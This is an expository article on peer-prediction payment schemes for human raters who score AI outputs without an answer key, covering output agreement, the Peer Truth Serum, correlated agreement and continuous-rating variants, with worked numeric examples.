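# Peer prediction for human raters of AI outputs when labels are scalar or free-form

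## Grading AI outputs without an answer key, and what exact agreement requires

Developers train a reward model on human judgments so that it can score the outputs of AI systems, then use its scores to train another model. The judgments come from raters, who may sort an output into a category, such as safe, borderline or unsafe, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. They may also give a number on a scale, such as 7.3 out of 10 (a scalar label), or write a critique in their own words (a free-form label).

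The requester (whoever collects and pays for the ratings) can check some of them, such as ratings of whether a solution to an equation is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Most labels can't be checked this way, because nobody has the correct score for how tactful a reply to a grieving person was, or the correct critique of a short story. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes the comparisons that people supply for training language models as typically subjective and not directly verifiable.

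Careful rating takes effort, and a rater on a flat fee earns as much for clicking at random as for reading closely. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) reports that online tasks attract a significant portion of workers who give random answers. If the truth will come out later, the requester should pay raters for accuracy against it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, notes that the same holds if the requester can verify even a random fraction of the reports. Peer prediction is meant for cases where neither is possible. It pays a rater by comparing their report with that of a peer, another rater of the same item, and so uses the peer's report in place of the missing answer. Whether this payment encourages honest ratings depends on what the rater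 believes about the peer, and much of the theory specifies those beliefs.

### The basic game

Suppose two raters examine the same chatbot answer and cannot talk to each other. Before reading it, each has a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the ratings the other might give. In many schemes the requester also announces a public prior, R, which is its own distribution over ratings and is usually built from past ones. Each rater then reads the answer and forms a private impression of it, called a signal in the literature. The signal is also evidence about the peer's impression, so a rater who finds an answer alarming should now think it more likely that the peer was alarmed too. The revised probabilities are the rater's posterior. Pr(y | x) is the probability that a rater who saw x assigns to the peer reporting y.

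The rater submits a report, which may not match the signal, and receives a payment that depends on both raters' reports. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each rater, in which nobody can raise their expected payment by changing strategy alone. A payment is incentive compatible if a rater who expects honest peers does best by being honest. Theorists usually want honesty to be strictly best. Under a flat fee, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of reporting. If careful, honest work earns strictly more, the requester can multiply all payments by a constant large enough for the gain to make up for the effort.

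The method that gave the field its name comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which *Management Science* published in 2005. The rater reports only a rating. The requester uses it to forecast a peer's rating and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a pleasant experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time. After an unpleasant experience, a buyer still believes there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a pleasant one, so a reward for agreement would tempt this buyer to hide the complaint. Under the paper's method, the buyer instead receives the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report, plus a constant to make the payments positive. Before adding the constant, the expected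 score is −0.69 for an honest complaint and −0.75 for false praise. The honest report scores higher because it leads the requester to compute exactly the forecast that the rater believes.

To do that computation, the requester must know how often products are good, and how often good and bad products each please their buyers. The raters must share those beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models, identifies this shared prior as the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. Simpler payments reward raters for matching each other and require the requester to know less.

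### Two ways to pay for a match

Output agreement pays a fixed sum C if the two reports are identical and nothing otherwise. Its best-known use was the ESP game of 2004, in which two strangers saw the same image and scored when both typed the same word. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) illustrate the mechanism's weakness with a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species.

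Under output agreement, a rater who saw x and reports y expects to earn C × Pr(y | x) if the peer is honest. Reporting x is therefore best exactly when x is also the peer's most likely report, meaning that Pr(x | x) is larger than Pr(y | x) for every other y. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such a belief self-dominating. The condition is reasonable when two people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same hour. It is much less reasonable for someone who dislikes a product that nearly everyone likes. However, output agreement needs no public prior, and raters may start from quite different beliefs.

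The Peer Truth Serum, which the same three authors developed, also pays only for identical reports, but it pays more for rare ones. A match on report r earns C / R(r). A rater who saw x and reports y now expects C × Pr(y | x) / R(y). If R equals the rater's own prior, this is C times the factor by which the observation raised or lowered the probability of y. Honesty is best when the rater's own signal is the report whose probability rose by the largest factor. This is the self-predicting condition:

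Pr(x | x) / Pr(x) > Pr(y | x) / Pr(y), for every y other than x.

Radanovic and his co-authors restate this requirement using Bayes' rule. A rater who saw x should believe that they were more likely to see x if the peer saw x than if the peer saw anything else. This belief seems modest, and a rater can hold it even if they know they are in the minority.

Suppose a requester sorts chatbot answers by safety and announces a public prior of 0.7 for safe, 0.2 for borderline and 0.1 for unsafe. A rater finds an answer unsafe but knows that most answers are safe and that other raters miss problems, so their posterior for a peer's report is 0.5 safe, 0.2 borderline and 0.3 unsafe. With C set to 1, output agreement pays an expected 0.5 for "safe" and 0.3 for the truthful report, "unsafe". The Peer Truth Serum pays an expected 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for "safe", 0.2/0.2 = 1 for "borderline" and 0.3/0.1 = 3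 for "unsafe". The expected payment for "unsafe" is 3 because the rater's posterior probability of an unsafe report is three times the prior.

The figures below for the first two signals show what the other raters might believe. They are one choice that fits the same prior.

| Rater saw | Expected peer report (safe / borderline / unsafe) | Output agreement pays best for | Peer Truth Serum's expected payment (safe / borderline / unsafe) |
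|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.79 / 0.14 / 0.07 | safe | 1.12 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Borderline | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | safe | 0.71 / 2.00 / 1.00 |
| Unsafe | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | safe | 0.71 / 1.00 / 3.00 |

Under output agreement, the best report is "safe" in every row, so a rater gains nothing by reading the answer. Always writing "safe" matches an honest peer 70% of the time, while two honest raters match only 66% of the time. Under the Peer Truth Serum, a rater who skips the reading expects a payment of exactly 1 whatever they write, because the chance of a match on r is R(r) and the payment for a match is 1/R(r). An honest rater expects about 1.49. The requester can subtract 1 from every payment so that uninformed reports earn nothing on average.

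### What can go wrong with the public prior and the beliefs

The Peer Truth Serum depends on R being close to raters' prior beliefs, and Faltings and his co-authors work out how close is enough. For each signal, they divide the ratio for the honest report by the next-best ratio and subtract 1. The smallest of these gaps is δ. The incentive to report honestly holds if R is within a fraction ρ of the raters' shared prior in every category, where ρ is below δ / (2 + δ). In the table, the rater who saw "safe" has the smallest gap (1.12 against 0.71), so the permitted error is about 22%.

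Larger errors can make a false report earn more than a true one. Suppose the requester uses old data and announces 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, while the raters know that unsafe answers are now twice as common. A rater who saw a safe answer then expects about 1.05 for reporting "safe" and 1.43 for reporting "unsafe". Faltings and his co-authors call such reports helpful because they push the running tally toward categories it under-represents. They prove that the tally still converges on the true distribution when raters' shared prior is better informed than R. That is some help to a pollster who asks a great many people one question. But a reward model learns from labels on particular answers, each with perhaps a few raters, so a false "unsafe" gives it a wrong label.

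The self-predicting condition can also fail where output agreement would have worked. Suppose a rater finds an answer safe but has a small doubt, and their posterior is 0.72 safe, 0.25 borderline and 0.03 unsafe. "Safe" is by far the most likely peer report. But relative to the prior, the probability of "borderline" has risen by 25% and that of "safe" by only 3%, so the Peer Truth Serum pays best for "borderline". This pattern arises naturally when categories have neighbours, as points on a rating scale do.

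A payment rule based on ratings alone has to assign each posterior to one report in advance, because the requester sees only the report and never the belief behind it. Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, represent each possible posterior as a point in a triangle (for three categories) and show that each payment rule divides the triangle into regions, one per report. A rater is honest if their posterior falls in the region for their signal. The posterior 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 falls in the "safe" region under output agreement and in the "unsafe" region under the Peer Truth Serum. Frongillo and Witkowski also prove that each of these two payments is the only one that works for its condition, up to rescaling and adding amounts that the rater cannot influence.

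Pairwise choices are an easier case. If nothing distinguishes two answers before anyone reads them, there is no popular option for a rater to pick without reading, and a rater who prefers the first should expect a peer to lean the same way. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove this for a broad class of ranking models in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Paying raters for agreeing on the order of each pair is then enough to make honest ranking their best strategy. The proof covers rankings and comparisons but does not carry over to numeric scores such as 7.3, where some scores are more common than others from the start.

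The calculations above assume that raters care only about their average payment. The rater who saw "unsafe" has a 30% chance of earning 10 by telling the truth, or a 50% chance of earning 1.43 by writing "safe". Telling the truth pays far more on average, but a rater who mainly wants to avoid earning nothing may write "safe". Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, find that no earlier mechanism prevents this without strong assumptions. Their own remedy has a full theoretical guarantee only for signals with two values.

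### Uninformative equilibria

Incentive compatibility describes only what a rater should do if the peers are honest. If they are not, raters can settle into an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which they report without regard to what they saw and still get paid. For example, if all raters always give the same label, none of them can gain by giving a different one, because it would never match a peer's.

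In the safety example, raters who all write "safe" earn the full sum every time under output agreement, while honest raters earn 66% of it. The Peer Truth Serum lowers the reward for always writing "safe" to 1.43, slightly below the 1.49 for honesty, but if everybody writes "unsafe", each match pays 10. Radanovic and his co-authors list this as a main drawback of the original scheme, since workers can collude on whichever answer is rarest under R. Waggoner and Chen show more generally that uninformative equilibria are virtually impossible to avoid when no report can be verified. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite an earlier proof that, with two raters, one item and two possible signals, any incentive-compatible payment based on ratings alone has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Experiments have given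 mixed results on how often paid raters find such strategies.

Raters can drift into such a pattern without any collusion. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study raters who form a fine-grained impression but can report only "high" or "low". In their example, each impression is the sum of a shared component and personal noise, both normally distributed around zero, and the requester asks for "high" above 0.1. A rater whose impression is 0.11 puts the chance that a peer is also above 0.1 at about 48%, so under output agreement "low" is the better report. If raters near the cutoff act on this, the effective cutoff rises, perhaps to 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to raters just above 0.13, and the cutoff keeps rising until everyone says "low". Only a cutoff of exactly zero is stationary, and any small disturbance would set it moving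 too. The usual analysis misses this drift because it assumes that raters perceive only the categories they report, which is implausible for someone who has just read a page of text.

### Asking for more than one rating

Minimal mechanisms ask raters only for the rating. They include output agreement, the Peer Truth Serum and the method of Miller et al. These mechanisms are the easiest for raters to use, but the requester has to get any knowledge of the prior from somewhere else.

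Another approach is to have each rater give a rating and forecast how others will rate, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, and its later variants. The requester can use the forecasts to see which ratings are more common than raters expected, so it doesn't need to know the prior in advance. Forecasting takes raters more time, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that the approach suits everyday use, since forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

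In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced a way to pay raters by comparing reports across many items, for questions with two possible answers. A rater earns 1 for agreeing with a peer on an item they both rated, and loses 1 if their report on a second item agrees with another rater's report on a third. Agreement that has nothing to do with the items cancels out. A group that always writes "safe" earns 1 − 1 = 0, while honest raters in the safety example would average 0.66 − 0.54 = 0.12. Shnayder and colleagues show that with more than two categories, this payment keeps its strongest guarantee only if a rater seeing one category makes a peer less likely to see any other. Peer grades from a large online course platform did not meet this condition. Shnayder and colleagues designed a replacement, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which also rewards pairs of different reports that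 tend to occur together.

Radanovic and his co-authors repaired the Peer Truth Serum along the same lines. Their version replaces the announced R with the frequency of each report across all the items in the batch, excluding the rater's own, and subtracts 1 from the resulting payment. If everyone writes "unsafe", that frequency is 1 and the payment falls to zero. Raters no longer need to know R or agree about it, but the batch must contain similar items and enough reports to make the frequencies reliable.

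### When no two reports are the same

Every payment for a match described so far assumes a short list of possible reports. In *Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms*, Richardson and Faltings (2023) say this is why peer prediction has largely stayed with categories. A scale from 0 to 10 in steps of a tenth has 101 values. If R gives 7.3 a probability of 0.01, the Peer Truth Serum pays 100 for a match that rarely occurs. On a continuous scale, any exact value has probability zero, so the formula divides by zero. A rater who reports 7.3 is also paid the same whether the peer reports 7.4 or 1.

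An alternative to requiring exact agreement is to pay raters more the closer their reports are. Waggoner and Chen analysed such payments, including one that pays two transcribers more when their transcripts differ by fewer characters. They found that these payments reliably elicit what both raters know, but don't in general guarantee that a rater will report what only they noticed. For example, a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3, but knows that most answers get about an 8, has reason to report something in between.

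Two honest raters will almost never give the same real number or write the same sentence, however closely they agree. The problem is worse with free text. One rater might write that the dose in a medical answer is too high, and another that the patient would be taking twice the safe amount. They have found the same error, but a rule that pays only for exact matches would pay them nothing.

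## Rating scales cut into fixed categories

The standard way to use an exact-match payment on a 0 to 10 scale is to cut the scale into bins and pay raters whose reports fall in the same one. For example, a requester could use five bins of two points each, with a score of exactly 8 going to the upper bin. Richardson (2024), in *Extensions of Peer Prediction Incentive Mechanisms*, illustrates the weakness of this method with people who report temperatures from their own sensors. If the requester compares only whole degrees, the decimal digits don't affect anyone's payment, so nobody has a reason to get them right.

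The same happens with ratings. Reports of 6.1 and 7.9 match because they fall in the same bin, despite being almost two points apart, while 7.9 and 8.1 do not. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 6.1 earns just as much by writing 7 or 7.9. The scores would therefore give a reward model no reliable information about which of two answers in the same bin is better. Richardson simulated the payments for reports at different distances from what the rater had observed, and found that a range of false reports earned the same maximum payment as the true one.

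Narrower bins recover the lost detail but make payments depend more on luck. Suppose all bins are equally common and honest raters choose the same bin twice as often as chance would predict. The Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matches on rarer reports, then pays an average of 2 per item to an honest rater and 1 to a rater who doesn't read the outputs. These averages don't depend on the number of bins, but the spread around them grows as bins are added. The table shows total payments over 100 items, with one standard deviation.

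| Number of bins | Payment for a match | Share of items on which an honest rater matches | Honest rater's total | Total without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 200 ± 24 | 100 ± 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 10% | 200 ± 60 | 100 ± 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 200 ± 140 | 100 ± 99 |

With 5 bins, careful raters almost always earn more than careless ones. With 100 bins, about one careful rater in eight would match nobody on any of 100 items and earn nothing. Richardson notes that such swings in pay may put off raters who dislike risk and make it hard for the requester to budget. For some jobs, there may be no bin width that gives both accurate reports and steady payments.

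### Raters near the edge of a bin

A rater whose impression is near the edge of a bin may also earn more by reporting the neighboring bin. This incentive starts the cutoff drifting in the high/low example of Frongillo and colleagues. They define a threshold strategy as any rule of reporting "high" above some cutoff τ, even if the requester announced a different cutoff.

In that example, the shared component and the personal noise are each normally distributed with variance 1. Since half of the variation is noise, a rater with impression x expects the peer's impression to be centred on x/2, with variance 1.5. For the rater at 0.11, the centre is 0.055, which is below the announced cutoff of 0.1, so "low" is the better report under output agreement.

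The average chance that a peer falls on the same side of the cutoff is 64% for raters above it and 69% for raters below it. Both exceed 50%, so honesty would be an equilibrium if raters perceived only the two categories. But these averages include many raters far from the cutoff, who have no reason to report the other category.

If the peers use a cutoff of τ, a rater is indifferent between the two reports when x/2 = τ, so the best reply to a cutoff of 0.1 is 0.2, and the best reply to 0.2 is 0.4. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only a small share of raters adjust at any moment, so the cutoff moves gradually instead of doubling at each step. A cutoff that starts below zero gradually falls until everyone reports "high".

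The effect is larger when the requester wants a demanding standard. Suppose ratings of chatbot answers centre on 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the requester wants "high" to mean 8 or more. With the same proportion of noise, a rater who would rate an answer 8.1 expects the peer's rating to be about 7, with only a 29% chance that it is 8 or more. Even a rater who would give 9.5 does better to report "low", and the two reports become equally good only at 10.

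How quickly raters would act on this depends on how much they gain by switching. The rater at 0.11 raises the chance of payment only from about 48% to 52%, which few people would notice. The rater at 8.1 raises it from 29% to 71%. Careful rating helps because it reduces the noise. If noise made up only a tenth of the variation, the break-even rating in the chatbot example would fall from 10 to about 8.2. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that raters who make little effort are the most likely to shift the cutoff.

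The general condition uses G(τ), the probability that a peer's impression is at or below τ when the rater's own impression is exactly τ. Under output agreement, a cutoff τ can be an equilibrium only if G(τ) = 1/2. If G is rising at that point, as it is when impressions cluster around a single peak, any small error pushes the cutoff further from equilibrium. When impressions have two well-separated peaks, a cutoff between them can be stable. For instance, if most programs either plainly work or plainly fail, raters have something close to two real categories.

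### Payments that subtract chance agreement

The Dasgupta-Ghosh mechanism deducts for agreement on unrelated items, so the average deduction for reporting "low" equals the share of all reports that are "low". A rater should therefore report "low" when the peer's chance of reporting "low" on this item is higher than that share. The equilibrium condition becomes G(τ) = F(τ), where F(τ) is the proportion of all impressions at or below τ.

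This removes the drift toward unanimity. In the normal example, Frongillo and colleagues find that the cutoff moves toward zero from any finite starting point and settles there. Zero is the median, so raters end up calling half of the items "high" and half "low". In the chatbot example, raters' best response to an announced cutoff of 8 is to use about 6.5, and later adjustments bring the cutoff down to 6. A rater who would score an answer 7 now earns more by calling it "high", although the requester set the cutoff at 8. The Peer Truth Serum has the same effect if the requester keeps R equal to the current share of each report, because with two possible reports both payments favour "low" under the same condition.

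Frongillo and colleagues tested two more elaborate mechanisms and found the same resting point:

- The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes proposed in 2012, asks each rater for a label and for the probability that others will report "high". The requester takes a second rater's forecast, moves it up if the first rater reported "high" or down if they reported "low", and scores the result against a third rater's label. The first rater's own forecast earns a separate score. In the normal example the cutoff again moves to the median, though more slowly than under Dasgupta-Ghosh.
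- Determinant mutual information, which Yuqing Kong introduced in 2020, compares two raters on four shared items, split into two pairs. For each pair of items, the requester counts the combinations of labels in a two-by-two table and computes its determinant. The payment is the product of the two determinants. If raters apply one cutoff to all four items, the median is again the stable choice.

The second mechanism has a further problem when raters can choose their four labels together. Suppose a rater finds the first answer excellent, the next two terrible and the fourth slightly below average. The honest labels are high, low, low, low. A pair of items with identical labels always has a determinant of zero, so these labels are certain to earn nothing. If the rater instead labels the fourth answer "high", the expected payment is about 0.3.

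The resting point also depends on how impressions are distributed, and a skewed distribution moves it toward the longer tail. If the distribution has three well-separated peaks, the Dasgupta-Ghosh mechanism has two stable cutoffs, one in each gap, so the requester has some choice. Otherwise the distribution determines what "high" means. This would matter for a reward model trained on several rounds of ratings, because as the AI system improved, its median answer would improve too, and "high" would mean a better answer than it did in the previous round.

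### Correlated agreement

When a scale has more than two grades, the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment gives raters a reason to stop distinguishing between neighbouring grades. The table below uses invented data for a five-point scale to show the percentage of items that receive each combination of grades from two honest raters.

| First rater \ second rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
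| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Each grade makes up 20% of the ratings, so two honest raters would agree on 20% of items by chance. They agree on 40%, and earn 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 per item on average. If both raters instead write 1 for every 1 or 2, and 5 for every 4 or 5, they agree on 64% of items, against 36% by chance. They then earn an average of 0.28 per item, which is 40% more, even though they give the requester less information.

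Shnayder and colleagues designed correlated agreement to remove this reward. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The requester collects ratings of many similar items, some of which two raters share. Raters must not know which items will count toward which part of the payment.
2. For each pair of grades, the requester calculates how often the two occur together on the same item and subtracts how often they would do so by chance. Chance is the product of the two grades' overall frequencies.
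3. If the difference is positive, the pair counts as a match and scores 1. All other pairs score 0.
4. A rater's payment for a shared item is the score of the two reports on it, minus the score of two reports on unrelated items.

In the example, chance would put 4% of items in every cell, so the pairs above 4% count as matches: the five identical pairs and all pairs of adjacent grades. The data therefore determine which reports are close enough to count as agreement. Shnayder and colleagues expect this banded pattern on ordered scales, and they found it in real peer grades from 104 questions in 17 online courses, with 325,523 assessments in total. The condition under which exact matching keeps its strongest guarantee held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

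Honest raters in the example now match on 84% of items, against 52% by chance, and earn 0.32. No joint strategy can earn more, because the average payment is always a sum of some of the differences from step 2, and honest reporting includes every positive difference and no negative ones. A rater who ignores the items earns zero on average, because the differences in each row of the table add up to zero.

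The learned neighbourhood is still coarse. If the five grades are bins on a 0 to 10 scale, 7.9 and 8.1 now match because they fall in adjacent bins, but so do 6.1 and 9.9. The exact number within a bin still doesn't affect the payment.

### When merging grades costs nothing

Under correlated agreement, raters can't gain by merging grades, but merging doesn't always lower their payment. It does in the example. If two raters both report 1 whenever their honest grade is 1 or 2, they lose the payment for items where one would honestly report 2 and the other 3, because 1 and 3 don't count as a match. Their average payment falls from 0.32 with honest reporting to 0.30.

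In a variant of this example, raters easily tell a 3 from a 4 but often confuse a 4 with a 5. Grades 3 and 4 might then occur together on only 3% of items, which is less than chance. Grades 4 and 5 would each match only 4 and 5. A rater could write 5 for every 4 without losing anything, even if all the peers were honest. The requester would lose the distinction between good and excellent answers, which matters for a reward model that has to pick the best of several.

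Shnayder and colleagues call grades "clustered" if they have the same set of matches, and they found clusters in roughly half of the 104 questions. They also prove that if the requester knows only which pairs of grades occur together more often than chance, no payment of this kind can make honesty strictly better than merging clustered grades. A rater who merges them must still read the item to report a grade in the right cluster.

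### What the requester has to learn

The requester usually doesn't know in advance which grades go together and has to estimate this from the same reports it pays for, so raters might try to influence the estimate. To limit this, Shnayder and colleagues split the items into two halves and use the reports on each half to decide which pairs of grades count as matches on the other. With enough items, honest raters earn close to the most that any strategy could earn, and raters who ignore the items earn less. The number of items their proof requires grows with the cube of the number of grades. Going from 5 grades to the 101 values of a 0 to 10 scale in tenths would multiply it by about 8,000, so correlated agreement also works best with fairly wide bins.

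The method described so far uses one set of matching pairs for everybody, which is a problem when some raters are stricter than others. Learning a separate set for each pair of raters would take far too many reports. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts raters into a few groups by how they report and learns which grades count as matching for each pair of groups. In the paper's example, some students grade essays accurately, while others use only the top grade, A, and the bottom grade, E. The mechanism might learn to reward an A from a student in the second group when a student in the first group gives the same essay a B. On eight real datasets from crowdsourcing platforms, a few groups were enough to keep the error from grouping low. For ratings of AI outputs, the same method could reward a lenient rater's 8 when a strict rater gives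 the same output a 6.

Dasgupta-Ghosh and correlated agreement both reward raters for agreeing, whatever they agree about. Shnayder and colleagues point out that students could grade essays by length instead of quality. Length takes less effort to judge, and two raters will agree about it more often. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because length varies from essay to essay, as quality does. Raters of chatbot answers could do the same. Rating honestly remains the better choice only if raters agree about quality strongly enough to earn more than they would from such shortcuts.

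### Asking for finer ratings and grouping them afterwards

Correlated agreement does not by itself let the requester choose where one grade ends and the next begins. Frongillo and colleagues studied the mechanism with raters who form fine-grained impressions and a requester who fixes which pairs of grades count as matching. In their example with normal distributions, they found at most one stable set of cutoffs that keeps all the grades in use, however many grades there are.

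Whether such a set exists depends on the matching rule and on how noisy the impressions are. If only identical grades match, three grades remain in use when the variance of each rater's noise is at most about two thirds of the variance that raters share, and four when it is at most a quarter. With more noise than that, raters drift back to using two grades, divided at the median. If adjacent grades also match, four grades remain distinct even when the two variances are equal, with cutoffs at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. This rule doesn't work for three grades, because the middle one would match every grade and always earn zero after the deduction.

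Their remedy uses this result. A requester who wants only "high" and "low" labels asks for four grades, pays raters when their grades are identical or adjacent, and then converts the grades to two labels. The requester can divide the grades at any of the three stable cutoffs. About 30% of items are labeled "high" if only the top grade counts, half if the top two count, and about 70% if the top three count. Asking directly for "high" or "low" would have allowed only the 50% split.

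More grades give the requester more places to divide the scale. Frongillo and colleagues also found a single stable set of cutoffs for five to eight grades, although when impressions are very noisy, the outermost cutoffs are so far out that raters seldom use the end grades. The requester still can't put a cutoff wherever it likes. In the chatbot example, four grades would have cutoffs at about 5, 6 and 7, so "high" could mean 7 or more but not 8 or more.

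## Matching within a random interval when raters also forecast their peers

A requester can avoid fixed bins by drawing a new interval around each report. In *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2014) proposed a payment that does this for raters who submit both a numeric rating and a forecast of how others will rate the same item. It was the first version of the Bayesian Truth Serum to work on a continuous scale.

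### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In Drazen Prelec's original scheme, part of the payment depends on the accuracy of the rater's forecast. The rest rewards ratings that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than raters predicted on average. To calculate this, the requester divides the rating's actual share by the geometric mean of its forecasts and takes the logarithm. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more widespread than other people do.

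Witkowski and Parkes give an example in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014), a corrected version of their 2012 paper. Raters who had a good experience expect 76% of the others to have had one too, while raters who had a bad experience expect 34%. If the true share is 76%, the average forecast is 63%. A rater who had a good experience therefore expects a score of 0.19 for saying so and −0.24 for denying it.

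These scores assume a very large crowd. With only three raters, the honest report has an expected total score of −0.45 and the false one has 0.30. The number of raters needed for honesty to score higher depends on the raters' prior, which the requester doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works with three raters, but only for questions with two options.

Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum to more than two options in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. To score the rating, they use the Peer Truth Serum but replace the public prior R with the peer's forecast, so their payment also relies on the self-predicting condition. They prove that with three or more options, no payment that scores the rating and the forecast separately is incentive compatible for every set of beliefs. Their 2014 payment therefore scores the two together.

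### Penalising agreement when the forecasts differ

To reward forecasts, the requester needs a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast against the actual outcome and gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report their true beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Examples are the logarithmic score, used in the method of Miller et al., and the quadratic score, which is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

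Each strictly proper scoring rule has a divergence, which measures how far apart two forecasts are. It equals the expected score a forecaster loses by submitting one forecast while believing the other. This is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities for the quadratic score, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the logarithmic score.

For ratings in categories, the 2014 payment has two parts:

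- The rater earns a strictly proper score for forecasting the peer's rating.
- The rater loses 1 if the two ratings agree but the divergence between the two forecasts is greater than a threshold, Θ.

Agreement itself earns nothing. The penalty works because raters who had the same impression should also have similar expectations about everyone else.

In the earlier safety example, the honest forecast of a rater who finds an answer unsafe is 0.5 safe, 0.2 borderline and 0.3 unsafe. The table shows what this rater would lose by lying under the quadratic score with Θ = 0.

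| Rating submitted | Forecast submitted | Expected penalty | Loss on the forecast | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | honest | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safe | that of a rater who saw "safe" | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Borderline | honest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Borderline | that of a rater who saw "borderline" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A rater can avoid the penalty by changing the forecast to fit the false rating, but then the forecast earns less.

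A threshold Θ of 0 assumes that raters with the same impression hold exactly the same beliefs afterwards. Faltings and colleagues know of no scenario in which that assumption is reasonable. A higher threshold allows raters to start from somewhat different priors. Two raters' forecasts must then be within Θ of each other if their impressions match and further apart if they differ. In the example, the closest forecasts, those for "borderline" and "unsafe", have a divergence of 0.08, so Θ must be below 0.08.

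With the quadratic score and a constant added, payments always fall between 0 and 3 units, so raters never owe money and the requester can fix a budget in advance. But little of the payment depends on careful work. In the safety example, an honest rater averages about 2.57 units per item, while one who never reads and always submits "safe" with the matching forecast averages 2.53. There is also an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty, in which all raters submit "safe", forecast that everyone will, and each earn the full 3 units.

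### A random interval for numeric ratings

Since numeric ratings almost never agree exactly, this penalty would rarely apply to them. Radanovic and Faltings therefore replace agreement with closeness:

1. The requester draws a width, δ, at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. The requester centres an interval of that width on the rater's report. For a report of 7.3 and a width of 0.4, the interval runs from 7.1 to 7.5.
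3. The rater loses 1 if the peer's rating falls inside the interval and the divergence between their forecasts is greater than δ × Θ, where Θ is now a constant set by the requester.
4. The rater also earns a strictly proper score for forecasting the peer's rating.

The test of the forecasts is therefore stricter when the interval is narrow. The constant must be large enough that honest raters always pass, whatever the interval's width.

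If the width were fixed at 1, a rater could change a rating slightly without risk, because peers near the false rating would have forecasts within the tolerance. Random widths prevent this. Suppose a rater's impression is 8 but they write 7.9. As the width shrinks toward zero, so does the tolerance, but the difference between the rater's forecast and those of peers who saw about 7.9 does not. Below some width, every peer inside the interval triggers the penalty. Such widths have a positive probability, so any false rating carries an expected penalty, and honesty is strictly best.

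### Setting the constant

Radanovic and Faltings work out the constant for normally distributed (Gaussian) beliefs. The shared component of raters' impressions has variance σ₀², and their personal noise has variance σ². With the logarithmic score, the divergence between the forecasts of honest raters who saw x and z is

D = k (x − z)² / (2σ²), where k = σ₀⁴ / [(σ₀² + σ²)(2σ₀² + σ²)].

Honest raters avoid the penalty if Θ is at least k / (2σ²). Since k is always below 1/2, setting Θ to 1 / (4σ²) is enough whatever σ₀ is. To choose Θ, the requester therefore needs only a lower bound on the noise. Radanovic and Faltings suggest that a requester who buys sensor readings could get this bound from the accuracy of a very good sensor. People judging chatbot answers have no such rated accuracy, so a cautious requester would have to assume little noise and set Θ high.

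A high Θ protects honest raters but lowers the expected penalty for lying. In the earlier chatbot example, ratings centre on 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and half the variance is noise. The formula gives a Θ of about 0.042. A rater who saw 8 but reports 7 and forecasts honestly expects to lose about 0.087 in penalties. If the requester doesn't know σ₀ and uses 1 / (4σ²), Θ is 0.125 and the expected loss drops to 0.015. If Θ is ten times 0.042, the expected loss is about 0.001.

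A rater loses almost nothing by misreporting slightly, even at the lowest of these settings. A rater who saw 8 and writes 7.9 risks the penalty only if the width is below about 0.011 and the peer's rating falls inside that interval. The expected loss is about 0.00001 of the penalty, or a thousandth of a cent if the penalty is one dollar. The payment does reward accuracy to the first decimal place, which fixed bins do not, but the reward is too small for any rater to notice.

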